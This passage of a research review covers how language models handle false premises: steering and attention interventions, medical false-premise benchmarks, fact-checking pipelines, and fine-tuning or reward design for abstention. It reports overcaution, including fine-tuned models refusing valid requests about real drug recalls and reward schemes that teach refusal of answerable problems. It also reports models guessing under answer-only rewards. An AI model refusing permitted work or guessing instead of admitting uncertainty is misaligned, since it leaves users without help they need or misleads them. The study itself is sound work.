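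Chen and colleagues then measured how much attention the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins, paid to the claim. In the early layers, the claim received about 0.6 times as much attention in a task as it did alone. In later layers, it received 2 to 2.3 times as much. They take this to mean that the task draws attention away from the claim while the model is settling on a response, and that attention returns too late. The later rise may be partly an artefact, because they multiplied attention by the prompt's length to allow for longer prompts. A prompt twice as long therefore scores twice as high for the same raw attention per token. The early drop is more reliable because it appears even though this adjustment raises the scores of longer prompts, but it doesn't show that reduced attention kept the model from flagging the claim.

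The hidden states at that last token overlapped in the early layers and separated clearly between layers 11 and 23. The researchers interpreted this as the point where the model commits to complying. But all the corrected claims were in bare requests and all the accepted ones were in tasks, so the separation may just reflect the request for LaTeX. A better test would compare tasks in which the model accepted the claim with tasks in which it corrected it.

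Davide and Collovà have somewhat better evidence that a model can have the right answer available and not give it. They looked at 25 replies in which Minerva repeated a falsehood while the true answer was still detectable in its hidden states. When they removed the component of the hidden states for the false word, the correct answer came back in 11 cases. Removing a random component, or one for an unrelated word, never brought it back.

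They also trained a simple classifier to detect truth from the hidden states, and it was right 77% of the time. Removing the component it relied on did not restore any correct answers, and they conclude that a model can contain information about truth that doesn't control what it writes. The general point is sound, but the test was odd, because there was little reason to expect that removing a truth signal would restore correct answers.

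Models may also fail at other steps. In mathematics, reasoning models can write down doubts and then override them, which fits Chen and colleagues' account. But the errors that Wang and colleagues found in fact-checking components suggest that the weak step is judging whether the claim is true.

### Interventions on hidden states

An earlier study, *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), attributed the failure to disrupted recall. It tested Llama-2 models on questions containing a false detail, such as why Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he actually won the 1921 prize. The questions covered only facts that the models could state when asked directly. On questions about films, the 13-billion-parameter model still gave the true detail in only 24.3% of its answers. The study traced much of the problem to a few attention heads, which move information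 between tokens. These heads seemed to disrupt recall around the false detail.

The FAITH method switches off about 1% of the attention heads at the false words. This raised accuracy on the film questions from 24.3% to 59.0%, and from 46.5% to 77.7% in the smaller model. Switching off random heads did not help. FAITH is limited as a remedy because someone must first know which words are false.

Chen and colleagues' first method, Correction Direction Steering, doesn't need this. It takes the average difference between hidden states in bare requests and in tasks, and adds that difference back while the model is writing:

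$$\mathbf{d}_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_{\text{iso}},\,x_{\text{ctx}})\in D}\left[\mathbf{h}_l(x_{\text{iso}})-\mathbf{h}_l(x_{\text{ctx}})\right], \qquad \mathbf{h}'_l=\mathbf{h}_l+\alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_l}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_l\rVert}$$

*D* is a set of 30 paired requests, separate from the test claims, in which the model corrected the claim in the bare version and accepted it in the task version. **h**ₗ(*x*) is the hidden state of the last token at layer *l*, and *α* sets the strength of the push. For Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers used layer 11 and *α* = 10.

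On the 134 claims that Qwen had accepted, steering raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%, while instructing the model to check facts raised it to 20.5%. In a trial on 20 claims, steering along the learned direction produced corrections in 50% of cases, compared with 10% for a random direction of the same strength, so the choice of direction matters. However, the 58.2% includes replies that expressed some doubt but still contained the requested content. The researchers scored Llama 3.1 8B more strictly, and its correction rate rose from 39.6% to 53.7%.

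Steering also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6% to 61.0%. Since the steering direction is the difference between a bare request and a task, adding it may partly cancel the user's instructions, including the ones that discouraged comment. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the steered replies kept to the requested format. They also didn't steer the model on true claims, so steering may have made it more likely to correct any claim, true or false.

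The second method, Dynamic Payload Amplification, needs no example pairs. It finds the tokens whose attention rises most between early and late layers, usually those of the claim, and adds their average hidden state to the last token at the final full-attention layer. It corrected 32.8% of the claims on Qwen and 50.0% on Llama. It worked on 43.0% of claims that got a detail wrong about something real, but on only 14.5% of wholly invented events, perhaps because the model has no competing fact to recall. Qwen's MMLU-Pro score rose to 86.7%, but I would not give that increase much weight.

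 The test had only 233 questions, and the scoring left out replies that hit the length limit.

Kumar and Chopra's interventions suggest that no single adjustment will fix every kind of deference. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing a direction associated with the verified source cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Removing a direction associated with the user cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6. Two other models showed the same pattern, so training a model to disagree with wrong users may leave it nearly as likely to agree with wrong sources.

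### Correcting the premise and answering anyway

Models can also point out a false premise and then help as if it were true. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 health questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. Each time, the clinician had rejected an assumption in the question and addressed a different problem. In one example, modelled on the real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to take out a splinter. She needs someone to examine the toe urgently, and instructions for removing a splinter could make things worse.

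The researchers put 100 of the questions to five models. They recorded whether each reply addressed at least one false assumption, and whether it also went along with the assumption by giving the requested help. They then repeated the test with the false assumptions listed in the prompt.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Accommodated it | Accommodated it when given the list |
|---|---|---|---|
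| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 replies must have done both, since 88 and 73 add up to 161. In the splinter case, GPT-5 warned that the toe might be infected and advised against removing the splinter if the toe was red. The woman had already said it was red, but GPT-5 still explained how to remove the splinter. Physicians read ten of GPT-5's replies that had addressed a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

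The last column is the most informative because the models did not have to detect the false assumptions themselves. When given the assumptions, they addressed at least one in 92–100% of replies, but still accommodated them in 33–60%. The models had the information and mentioned it, but often failed to act on it. Asking them to identify false assumptions themselves before answering helped less, lowering GPT-5's accommodation rate only from 73% to 72% and Claude's from 60% to 55%.

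A reply counts as accommodation if it describes how to remove the splinter, even if it sends the woman to a doctor first. This strict standard seems reasonable when following the instructions could injure someone, but less so when the extra information is harmless. Sambara and colleagues also included no questions with sound assumptions, so their test can't measure how often models redirect people needlessly.

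## Prompts and fact-checking steps, and what they cost on sound questions

Developers can change how a model treats premises without retraining it, either by rewording its instructions or by adding a step that checks the user's claims before the model answers. Both approaches can make models correct more false premises, but they usually also make models reject more true ones.

### Extracting and checking the premises of one question

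Most added checks follow a three-step pipeline that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2021. Given the question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", the pipeline extracts the claim that some linguist invented the lightbulb, checks it against a source, and writes a reply based on the result.

Kim and colleagues tied their extraction rules to particular words and constructions. "Which linguist" triggers a rule that produces "some linguist invented the lightbulb", and a possessive such as "Ecuador's flag" produces the claim that Ecuador has a flag. One of the researchers read 162 claims the rules generated from 53 questions and judged 82.7% to be valid presuppositions.

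Checking the claims was harder. The system searched the Wikipedia page linked to each question for a sentence that supported the claim, using a model trained to judge whether one sentence supports another. If it found none, it labelled the claim unverifiable. The best version labelled 79% of the test claims correctly, barely more than the 78% it would have scored by giving every claim the more common label.

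False premises are hard to catch partly because documents rarely mention what doesn't exist. In one real search query, a user asked for the stock symbol of Mars, the sweet maker, which has none because its shares aren't publicly traded. A page about Mars may never mention this. A checker that flags a premise only when the page explicitly contradicts it will miss the error, but one that rejects whatever the page leaves out will also reject many true claims.

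Kim and colleagues used a template to reply that a question is unanswerable because "we could not verify that" a claim it assumes is true, such as that some linguist invented the lightbulb. They avoided calling the claim false because a single page usually can't settle whether it is.

Wang and colleagues tested a version in which a language model does all three steps, each with its own prompt. The model first lists the question's premises, then labels each one true or false, from memory or with the help of retrieved passages. Finally, it corrects any premise it labelled false and answers on the corrected basis, so it can reply that no linguist invented the lightbulb and then name someone who helped invent it. This version has no "unverifiable" label, so the model has to label a premise true or false even when it can't determine which.

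### Looking claims up in a knowledge graph

Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, built a system that checks claims against a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them. One test question asks whether the film *The Dark Knight* received the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. GPT-4o-mini rewrites this as a relation, "is a recipient of", between the film and the awards. A search finds the closest fact in the graph, and GPT-4o-mini decides whether the question contains a false premise. If it does, the system adds a note saying so before passing the question to the model that answers.

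In this case the search found that the film had received the 81st Academy Awards. The system flagged the question, and the model correctly answered no. But the retrieved fact doesn't contradict the claim, since a film can win both awards. The checker must have either drawn the right answer from its training or treated an award missing from the retrieved fact as one the film never won. The second method is fairly safe in this test, because the true-premise questions come from facts in the same graph. Elsewhere, it would lead the checker to reject true claims that the graph omits.

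The best version flagged 94.4% of the false premises and about 1% of the true ones. However, the published rates imply that the test had 90 false-premise questions and only 15 true-premise ones. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the same version flagged 81.1% of the false premises and 60.0% of the true ones.

On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini without retrieval flagged 18.8% of the false claims and 1.5% of the true ones. With retrieval and the rewritten claims, it flagged 94.1% of the false claims and 16.3% of the true ones. Retrieval made the checker better at telling false claims from true ones (*d′*, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 to 2.5), but the checker also wrongly flagged about eleven times as many true claims.

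Qin and colleagues compared six models' answers with and without the added note, and five improved by a modest 1 to 3 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini rose from 83.8% to 92.4%, but it got the same score with no lookup when given a generic warning that the question might contain a false premise. The test also uses yes-or-no questions. Asking whether a film won an award doesn't assume that it did, so the test doesn't show whether the method works on questions that do make such assumptions.

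### Prompts tuned to catch false premises

In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of a more suspicious prompt. Their benchmark has 585 questions written as if by cancer patients and their relatives. In one, companions have told a 70-year-old woman with advanced lymphoma that she will get no treatment, and her child asks what to expect. Doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it, so a reply that only describes palliative care could lead the family to give up a useful treatment.

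The benchmark's questions were chosen to be hard. According to an earlier version of the paper (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote the questions from a list of 994 cancer myths, and the researchers kept those that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to correct. Physicians then reviewed 888 of these and approved 585. Low scores on this benchmark therefore don't mean that models do as badly on typical patient questions.

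In the 2026 version, no model corrected more than 43% of the false premises, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers then used GEPA, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The optimised prompts raised the correction rate to 80%. But on 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained no false premise, the models still claimed to find one 41% of the time. Scores on other medical benchmarks fell by 10% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 80 into 72.

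Having several models confer didn't help either. The 2025 version of the paper tested MDAgents, a system in which models play doctors who discuss a case. It corrected 2.2% of the false premises, compared with 5.8% for GPT-4o alone.

### The same trade-off across methods and benchmarks

Wang and colleagues (August 2026) asked whether the performance drop on true-premise questions is limited to one method or benchmark. They used Cancer-Myth, the real questions from (QA)² and CREPE, and SynQA², which pairs a question based on a true fact with a version that changes a name, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

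They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four smaller open models, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. The simplest method was to put the question to the model with no mention of premises. The others, some of which they tried on only one or two models, were:

- an instruction to look for errors before answering (Self-Dual-Critique)
- a separate yes-or-no question about whether the request contains a false premise, followed by a reply based on the verdict (FP Identification)
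- GEPA prompts optimised on false-premise questions alone, or on both kinds of question
- the extract-and-check pipeline
- PreWoMe, a variant in which the model writes itself feedback on the premises and a guideline for answering
- Question to Statement, a variant that turns the question into a statement before extracting the premises
- FAITH, Yuan and colleagues' method of switching off attention heads
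- fine-tuning.

Gemini 3 Flash also scored the replies from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, 5 means a clear and well-explained correction, and 1 means the reply ignored or reinforced the false claim. On a true-premise question, 5 means an ordinary answer, and 1 means the reply wrongly claimed to find a false premise. The researchers checked these scores against three human annotators on the other three benchmarks but not on Cancer-Myth, which requires medical expertise.

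The table gives average scores for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without retrieved passages, calculated from the published share of replies at each score. The last column weights questions with and without a false premise by how common they are in real use, assuming 13% have one.

| Method | False-premise questions | True-premise questions | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
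| Question alone | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Instruction to look for errors | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| Extract and check | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Question to Statement | 4.37 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| GEPA, false-premise questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Yes-or-no question about false premises | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

Every method that did better on false-premise questions did worse on true-premise ones, and Wang and colleagues found the same in almost all their comparisons. They conclude that simply asking the question is best under the weighted score. On Cancer-Myth, though, the prompts optimised on both kinds of question did equally well, with both methods averaging about 4.65 across the four retrieval settings tried with Gemini. On CREPE, the same kind of optimisation lowered Gemini's weighted score without retrieval from 4.85 to 4.56.

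Performance on sound questions often fell much further in the smaller models. Answering directly, Llama-3-8B gave normal answers to all 100 true-premise questions in Cancer-Myth. With the extract-and-check pipeline, it gave a normal answer to only one, though the share of false premises it fully corrected rose from 3% to about half.

At the other extreme, the pipeline made little difference to Gemini on CREPE. Without retrieval, Gemini fully corrected 70% of false premises whether or not it used the pipeline, while fully ordinary answers to true-premise questions fell from 100% to 93% with the pipeline. The choice of checker mattered much more. With four retrieved passages, 92% of answers to true-premise questions were fully ordinary when Gemini did its own checking, but only 65% were when MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model, did it. The rate of full corrections was about the same with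 either checker.

A model can correct many more false premises without getting better at telling them from true ones. On SynQA², the pipeline raised Gemini's full corrections from 76% to 93%, but needless challenges to true premises also rose, from 8% to 27%. Using these as the hit and false-alarm rates, *d′*, which measures how well Gemini distinguishes false premises from true ones, is about 2.1 both before and after, so the pipeline only made Gemini readier to object.

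With the yes-or-no method, a model's readiness to challenge premises can vary widely. Gemini wrongly challenged 95% of the true-premise questions on Cancer-Myth when it had no passages. With web search turned on, it challenged 1%, but the share of false premises it fully corrected fell from 92% to 28%.

FAITH had almost no effect on Cancer-Myth, but the test wasn't fair. Wang and colleagues switched off the attention heads reported in the original study and don't appear to have looked for the equivalent heads in each new model.

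### Why the checking step rejects true claims

A pipeline can reject a question with true premises because it extracted a claim the user never made or because it misjudged a true one. Wang and colleagues gave the checkers correctly written premises, so any errors had to come from the checking. The table shows how the checkers did on 300 false and 300 true premises from SynQA², first from memory and then with four retrieved passages.

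| Checker | False premises rejected | True premises accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% → 95.0% | 74.0% → 67.7% | 2.07 → 2.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% → 95.0% | 22.7% → 44.3% | 1.00 → 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% → 96.7% | 26.0% → 32.0% | 0.78 → 1.37 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 96.3% → 81.7% | 15.0% → 42.3% | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 98.0% → 95.0% | 9.0% → 43.0% | 0.71 → 1.47 |

OLMo-3-7B rejected a larger share of the false premises than Gemini, but it also rejected 85% of the true ones, so its "false" verdict is very weak evidence that a premise is false. Its *d′* without passages is 0.75, compared with Gemini's 2.07.

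Wang and colleagues report that retrieved passages help the open models accept true premises and make Gemini reject more of them. Judged by *d′*, Llama, Qwen and Gemma got better at telling true premises from false ones, but OLMo only became more lenient, accepting more premises of both kinds. Gemini became slightly stricter, and its *d′* barely changed. Web search helped Gemini a little, raising its acceptance of true premises to 76.3% and its *d′* to about 2.2.

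Letting Gemini reason before giving its verdict didn't help. With four passages, it accepted 53.0% of true premises when it reasoned first, down from 67.7% without reasoning, and rejected about the same share of false ones.

On Cancer-Myth, no checker accepted more than 42.2% of the true premises in any setting. Gemini accepted 32.8% from memory, and a version of Llama trained for clinical use accepted 31.0%. When Gemma received every available passage, it rejected 61% of the false premises and 63% of the true ones, which is no better than chance.

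The researchers blame checkers that reject whatever they can't prove. The prompt probably contributes, because it allows only "true" or "false" as an answer, even though a claim about a particular patient is often unverifiable.

Some of the supposedly true premises in the cancer questions are also doubtful out of context. In one question, a man writes that an oncologist strongly recommended that his wife end her pregnancy after a breast cancer diagnosis. Wang and colleagues turned this into the premise that ending the pregnancy "is recommended for breast cancer treatment". The advice was for one patient, so a checker could reasonably refuse to endorse it as a general rule. Wang and colleagues marked such premises as a doctor's advice, but the checking prompt has no place for that information. The low acceptance rates on Cancer-Myth therefore probably overstate the problem. This objection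 applies less to SynQA² because its premises are plain facts about named people and things.

### How often a rejection would be right

If 13% of questions had a false premise, even Gemini would wrongly reject more questions than it rightly rejected. If a chatbot received 1,000 questions with one premise each, 130 of the premises would be false. A checker with Gemini's error rates on SynQA² when working from memory would reject 120 of those 130, along with 226 of the 870 true premises, so only 35% of its 346 rejections would be right. With OLMo's rates, about 14% would be right, hardly better than the 13% expected from rejecting questions at random.

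A checker that catches 92.3% of false premises would have to reject fewer than about 14% of true ones for most of its rejections to be right. Every checker in the table rejects a much larger share of true premises.

Real questions often have more than one premise, which gives a checker more chances to reject a true one. Kim and colleagues' rules produced about three claims per question. If a checker had an independent 26% chance of rejecting each of three true premises, it would wrongly challenge about 60% of the true-premise questions. This estimate is pessimistic because a checker's errors probably aren't independent and many extracted claims are trivial. Complete pipelines also do better than their checkers alone would suggest. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini's pipeline needlessly challenged 32% of the true-premise questions, although its checker rejected 67% of the hand-written true premises.

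The 13% figure comes from only 100 WildChat questions, so the true share could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%. Across that range, between roughly a quarter and a half of Gemini's rejections would be right. A second annotator disagreed with the first on 15% of the questions, which is more than the 13% counted as having false premises. The researchers also discarded questions they couldn't label without specialist knowledge, which may have lowered the figure.

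Other estimates come from different kinds of questions. CREPE's figure of about a quarter comes from people asking about things that puzzle them. Kim and colleagues' figure of 21% covers only *unanswerable* search queries, although Wang and colleagues cite it as a share of natural questions. Unanswerable queries made up about half of the dataset, so the share of all queries would be nearer 11%. Even that may include some queries whose presuppositions are true but not mentioned on the linked Wikipedia page.

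### How much gain would justify the loss

The weighted score puts a price on this trade-off. If *V*_F and *V*_T are a method's average scores on false-premise and true-premise questions, its overall score is

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

If a method loses one point on true-premise questions, the overall score falls by 0.87. Offsetting that would take a gain of 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7 points, on false-premise questions, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. Even if a method raised the score on false-premise questions from 1 to 5, losing more than about 0.6 points on true-premise questions would lower the overall score.

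This arithmetic gives a point equal weight on both scales, but the two often don't matter equally. Telling a user that a true premise is false can mislead them or waste their time, but if the lymphoma patient's family is left believing that nothing can be done, she could die. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini's prompts optimised only on false-premise questions raised scores on those questions by 2.71 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.44. If 13% of questions had false premises, these prompts would be worth using if a point on a false-premise question mattered about six times as much as a point on a true-premise one. If the two mattered equally, about 47% of questions would need to have false premises for the gain to offset the loss.

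A needless correction can also do harm in medicine, for instance by leading a patient to doubt sound advice from an oncologist. No single weight will suit every use, so a developer would have to choose one for the setting. Publishing separate scores for the two kinds of question, as Wang and colleagues do, makes that possible.

### When a rejection shows knowledge

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models often can't judge whether a claim is true. This seems to conflict with the evidence that models can recognize a false claim but fail to flag it. Chen and colleagues found that models corrected 80–99% of false claims in bare requests but accepted many of them when the request became a writing task.

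The two findings are compatible, because rejecting a false claim proves knowledge only if the model also accepts true ones. Suppose a model knows whether a claim is true for a share *k* of claims and guesses on the rest, rejecting those with probability *r*. Its two rates are then

$$\text{hit rate} = k + (1-k)\,r, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = (1-k)\,r$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *k*. Using SynQA² rates recalled from memory, *k* is about 66% for Gemini and 11% for OLMo, although both rejected more than 90% of false premises. These figures are rough, because the calculation assumes that a model either knows a claim or doesn't, and that it knows true and false claims equally often. Still, the gap between the two models shows that a high rejection rate on false claims proves little by itself.

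Chen and colleagues didn't test true claims, so nobody can do the same subtraction for their models. Some of the 80–99% may reflect a habit of objecting, but probably not most of it, because models object less when they answer a question than when prompted for a verdict. As a checker, Llama-3-8B rejected 77.3% of SynQA²'s true premises. When it answered questions directly, it needlessly challenged 31% of the true-premise questions in SynQA² and only about 2% of those in CREPE. Some corrections also include the right fact, which a habit of objecting is unlikely to produce. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly wrote that the Model S reached customers in 2012.

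The same model can therefore have both problems, on different claims. If the model has learned the launch year but the wording of the task keeps the year out of its answer, an instruction to correct errors may be enough. If it hasn't learned the year, the same instruction will mostly make it flag more claims, including true ones.

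## Training models to flag false or missing premises

An instruction to look for errors applies to every request, which is partly why it causes so many needless corrections. Training can be more selective, because examples and rewards can teach a model to object to requests with false or missing premises and answer the rest. Whether the model learns this distinction depends heavily on how training treats requests with sound premises.

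### Fine-tuning on paired questions

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Won't Get Fooled Again* that large models would compare the size of tigers' eggs and chickens' eggs, even though most of the same models answered no when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. They concluded that the models already had the knowledge and needed training to use it.

To build the FalseQA dataset, Hu and colleagues had twenty people write 2,365 questions with obvious false premises, such as "How long has the Sun been transparent?" The writers also explained each error and changed as few words as possible to make the premise true. For example, they changed a request to list software developed by Edison into a request to list software developed by Bill Gates. Because the paired questions are so similar, a model can't easily tell them apart by style.

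They used it to fine-tune MACAW-11B, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. The model learned to label each question as tricky or true, then explain the error in a tricky question or answer a true one. The researchers also tested the model on science questions from another dataset to see how the training affected its answers to ordinary questions. The answer scores below, out of 100, measure overlap with reference answers.

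| Training | False-premise questions flagged | Ordinary questions flagged | Score for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs, with replay | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
| All 1,187 training pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| All pairs, with replay | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

After training on 256 pairs, the model objected to most false premises, but it also flagged about a quarter of the ordinary questions. Mixing batches of ordinary questions into the training, known as "replay", nearly eliminated these needless flags. The model's answers recovered only partly, scoring 30.4 compared with 55.0 before any training. Training on the full dataset with replay damaged the answers much less.

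The sound question in each pair is a harder check, because it resembles the questions the model has learned to reject. The model trained on all the pairs with replay was right on 86.7% of FalseQA questions overall, which means it flagged about 12% of the sound ones. That gives a *d′* of about 2.2, up from roughly 1 before training, so the model got better at telling false premises from true ones.

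Paired examples can also help when they appear only in the prompt. Without any examples, one version of GPT-3 flagged 98.5% of the false-premise questions, but its overall accuracy of 53.2% implies that it also wrongly flagged about 92% of the sound ones. Adding four pairs to the prompt mainly reduced these wrong flags, to about 39% of the sound questions, while the model still flagged 90.6% of the false-premise ones.

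FalseQA's premises are deliberately absurd, such as the claim that the Sun is transparent. A model that learns to reject them may still accept a plausible mistake about a medicine, but the study didn't test this. ChatGPT could already answer questions like FalseQA's well in 2023. Hu and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained it on similar questions, but they couldn't check because the company hadn't released the training data.

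### Fine-tuning on rejections alone

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-era models on requests that treat two names for one drug as two different drugs. Each request was for a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug has new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. All the models had matched the names almost perfectly in earlier tests, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs.

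Prompts helped the larger models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both rejected the request for the right reason in 94% of cases when the prompt allowed them to reject it and instructed them to recall the relationship between the names first. Llama-3-8B became more likely to refuse, but mostly without saying what was wrong.

The researchers then turned this prompted behaviour into training data. They gave three GPT models both hints and collected their replies for 50 drug pairs in both directions (brand to generic and generic to brand), which made 300 examples. They used these to fine-tune two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, to give the same replies without the hints.

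After training, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, up from 12, and gave the correct reason for 79, up from 5. Llama-3-8B rejected 99, up from 30, and gave the correct reason for 70. The other rejections still avoided spreading false information, but they didn't tell the user that the two names refer to the same drug.

Chen, Gao and colleagues also tried pairs of names for the same singer or other performer, writer, or place, such as a writer's real name and pseudonym. They describe the results as similar to those for cancer drugs but show them only in a chart, without stating any rates.

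All 300 training requests were illogical, so the models saw no examples of requests they should comply with. To check for over-correction, the researchers wrote 20 valid requests based on real drug recalls, cancelled events and government announcements. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of them and Llama-3-8B with 12. The researchers still say the training "did not lead to over-rejection", noting that the models always explained their refusals by saying the request might be unrealistic.

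That explanation doesn't make the refusals harmless. Someone who needs a letter about a real recall still doesn't get one, and calling the recall unrealistic may make them doubt it. A model can't know about a recall that happened after its training, so "unrealistic" may often mean only that the model couldn't confirm it. The fact-checkers in Wang and colleagues' study made the same mistake when they rejected claims they couldn't prove.

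The refusal rates of 25% and 40% are uncertain because they come from only 20 requests. But if they hold and 13% of requests were illogical, as in the WildChat estimate for false presuppositions, only about 37% of GPT-4o-mini's rejections would be correct, and about 27% of Llama's.

The fine-tuned models scored about as well as before on ten general and medical benchmarks, which shows that they kept their knowledge. But these scores are weak evidence of whether the models over-correct, because exam questions rarely look like suspicious requests.

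### Why rewarding right answers discourages stopping

Reasoning training usually rewards only correct final answers. If every training problem has an answer, a guess sometimes earns a reward but "I don't know" never does, so training makes the model more likely to guess instead of saying it doesn't know.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect by training four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a human-labelled collection. After training, it refused 8%, and the other three models refused 1% or fewer. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models abstain less than the models they came from, and it is stronger evidence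 of cause because Shi and colleagues ran the training themselves.

To counter the effect, the researchers had o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, turn answerable problems into unanswerable ones. It deleted essential facts or made them vague, introduced contradictions, or removed the question. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version leaves out "starting with 1".

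A model trained in the usual way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. This answer fits, since the numbers from 27 to 44 have the right average once 37 is removed. But the numbers from 1 to 69 also have the right average once 7 is removed, and the altered problem gives no reason to prefer either answer. The model had checked its arithmetic but had not identified the length of the list as its own assumption.

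Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. A correct answer to an answerable problem still earned 1, and "I don't know" now earned 1 on an unanswerable problem. Everything else earned 0.

The table compares models trained only on answerable problems with models trained on the 10% mix. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems, and AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems.

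| Model | Unanswerable maths refused (UMWP) | Unanswerable factual questions refused | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

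The three larger models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems and lost a few points on school mathematics. The smallest learned almost nothing from the 10% mix, but it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share rose to 30%. Its accuracy on AMC 2023 fell by 10 points, probably not because of over-refusal, since it rarely refused math problems. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, which is too few to say much about such changes.

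The reward itself gives a model a reason to refuse hard problems that do have answers. Let *p* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and *q* the chance that the model would solve it if it were answerable. Refusing earns *p* on average and answering earns (1 − *p*)*q*, so refusing pays when

$$p > \frac{q}{1+q}$$

If the model would solve an answerable problem 90% of the time, it gains by refusing only when *p* is above about 47%. For an Olympiad problem it would solve 25% of the time, the threshold drops to 20%. A needless refusal and a wrong answer get the same reward, so the model loses little by giving up on problems it would probably get wrong.

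The formula also shows why the mix of answerable and unanswerable problems matters. Suppose a model can't tell the two apart at all. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, refusing every problem of a given type is better than attempting them only when the model solves fewer than about 11% of the answerable ones. If half are unanswerable, refusing every problem is better unless the model solves every answerable one.

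Real models can partly tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so they don't refuse everything, but training on unanswerable problems can still lower their accuracy on answerable questions. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of the unanswerable questions. Its average accuracy on answerable ones fell to 45%, from about 55% with no unanswerable training problems, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at 50–53%, so the loss in accuracy also depends on the model.

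Some of the training examples were wrong too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes correct. Many of the rest were presumably still answerable, and the training would have rewarded the model for refusing to answer them.

### GRIL: rewarding a model for asking early

Refusing a problem because a number is missing ends the conversation, even though the user could often supply the number. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIL, a training method that rewards a model first for reporting that information is missing and then for solving the problem once the information is supplied.

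They deleted a sentence containing a number from mathematics problems and had a language model check that the result was unsolvable. Half of the training problems were incomplete in this way, and half were intact. During training, a simulated user knew which was which. Each conversation went as follows:

1. The model receives a problem and either tries to solve it or reports that information is missing.
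2. If a sentence is missing and the model reports this, the simulated user supplies the sentence and the model tries to solve the problem.
3. If a sentence is missing but the model gives an answer anyway, the user replies that the answer is wrong and the model gets another turn.
4. If nothing is missing but the model reports a gap, the user says so and the model loses part of its reward.
5. The conversation ends with a correct answer or after four turns. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the model, while limiting how far it can drift from its original version.

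For an incomplete problem, the reward has two parts:

$$R_{\text{incomplete}} = \alpha\, r_{\text{base}}\,\gamma_d^{\,n} + \beta\, r_{\text{correct}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$$

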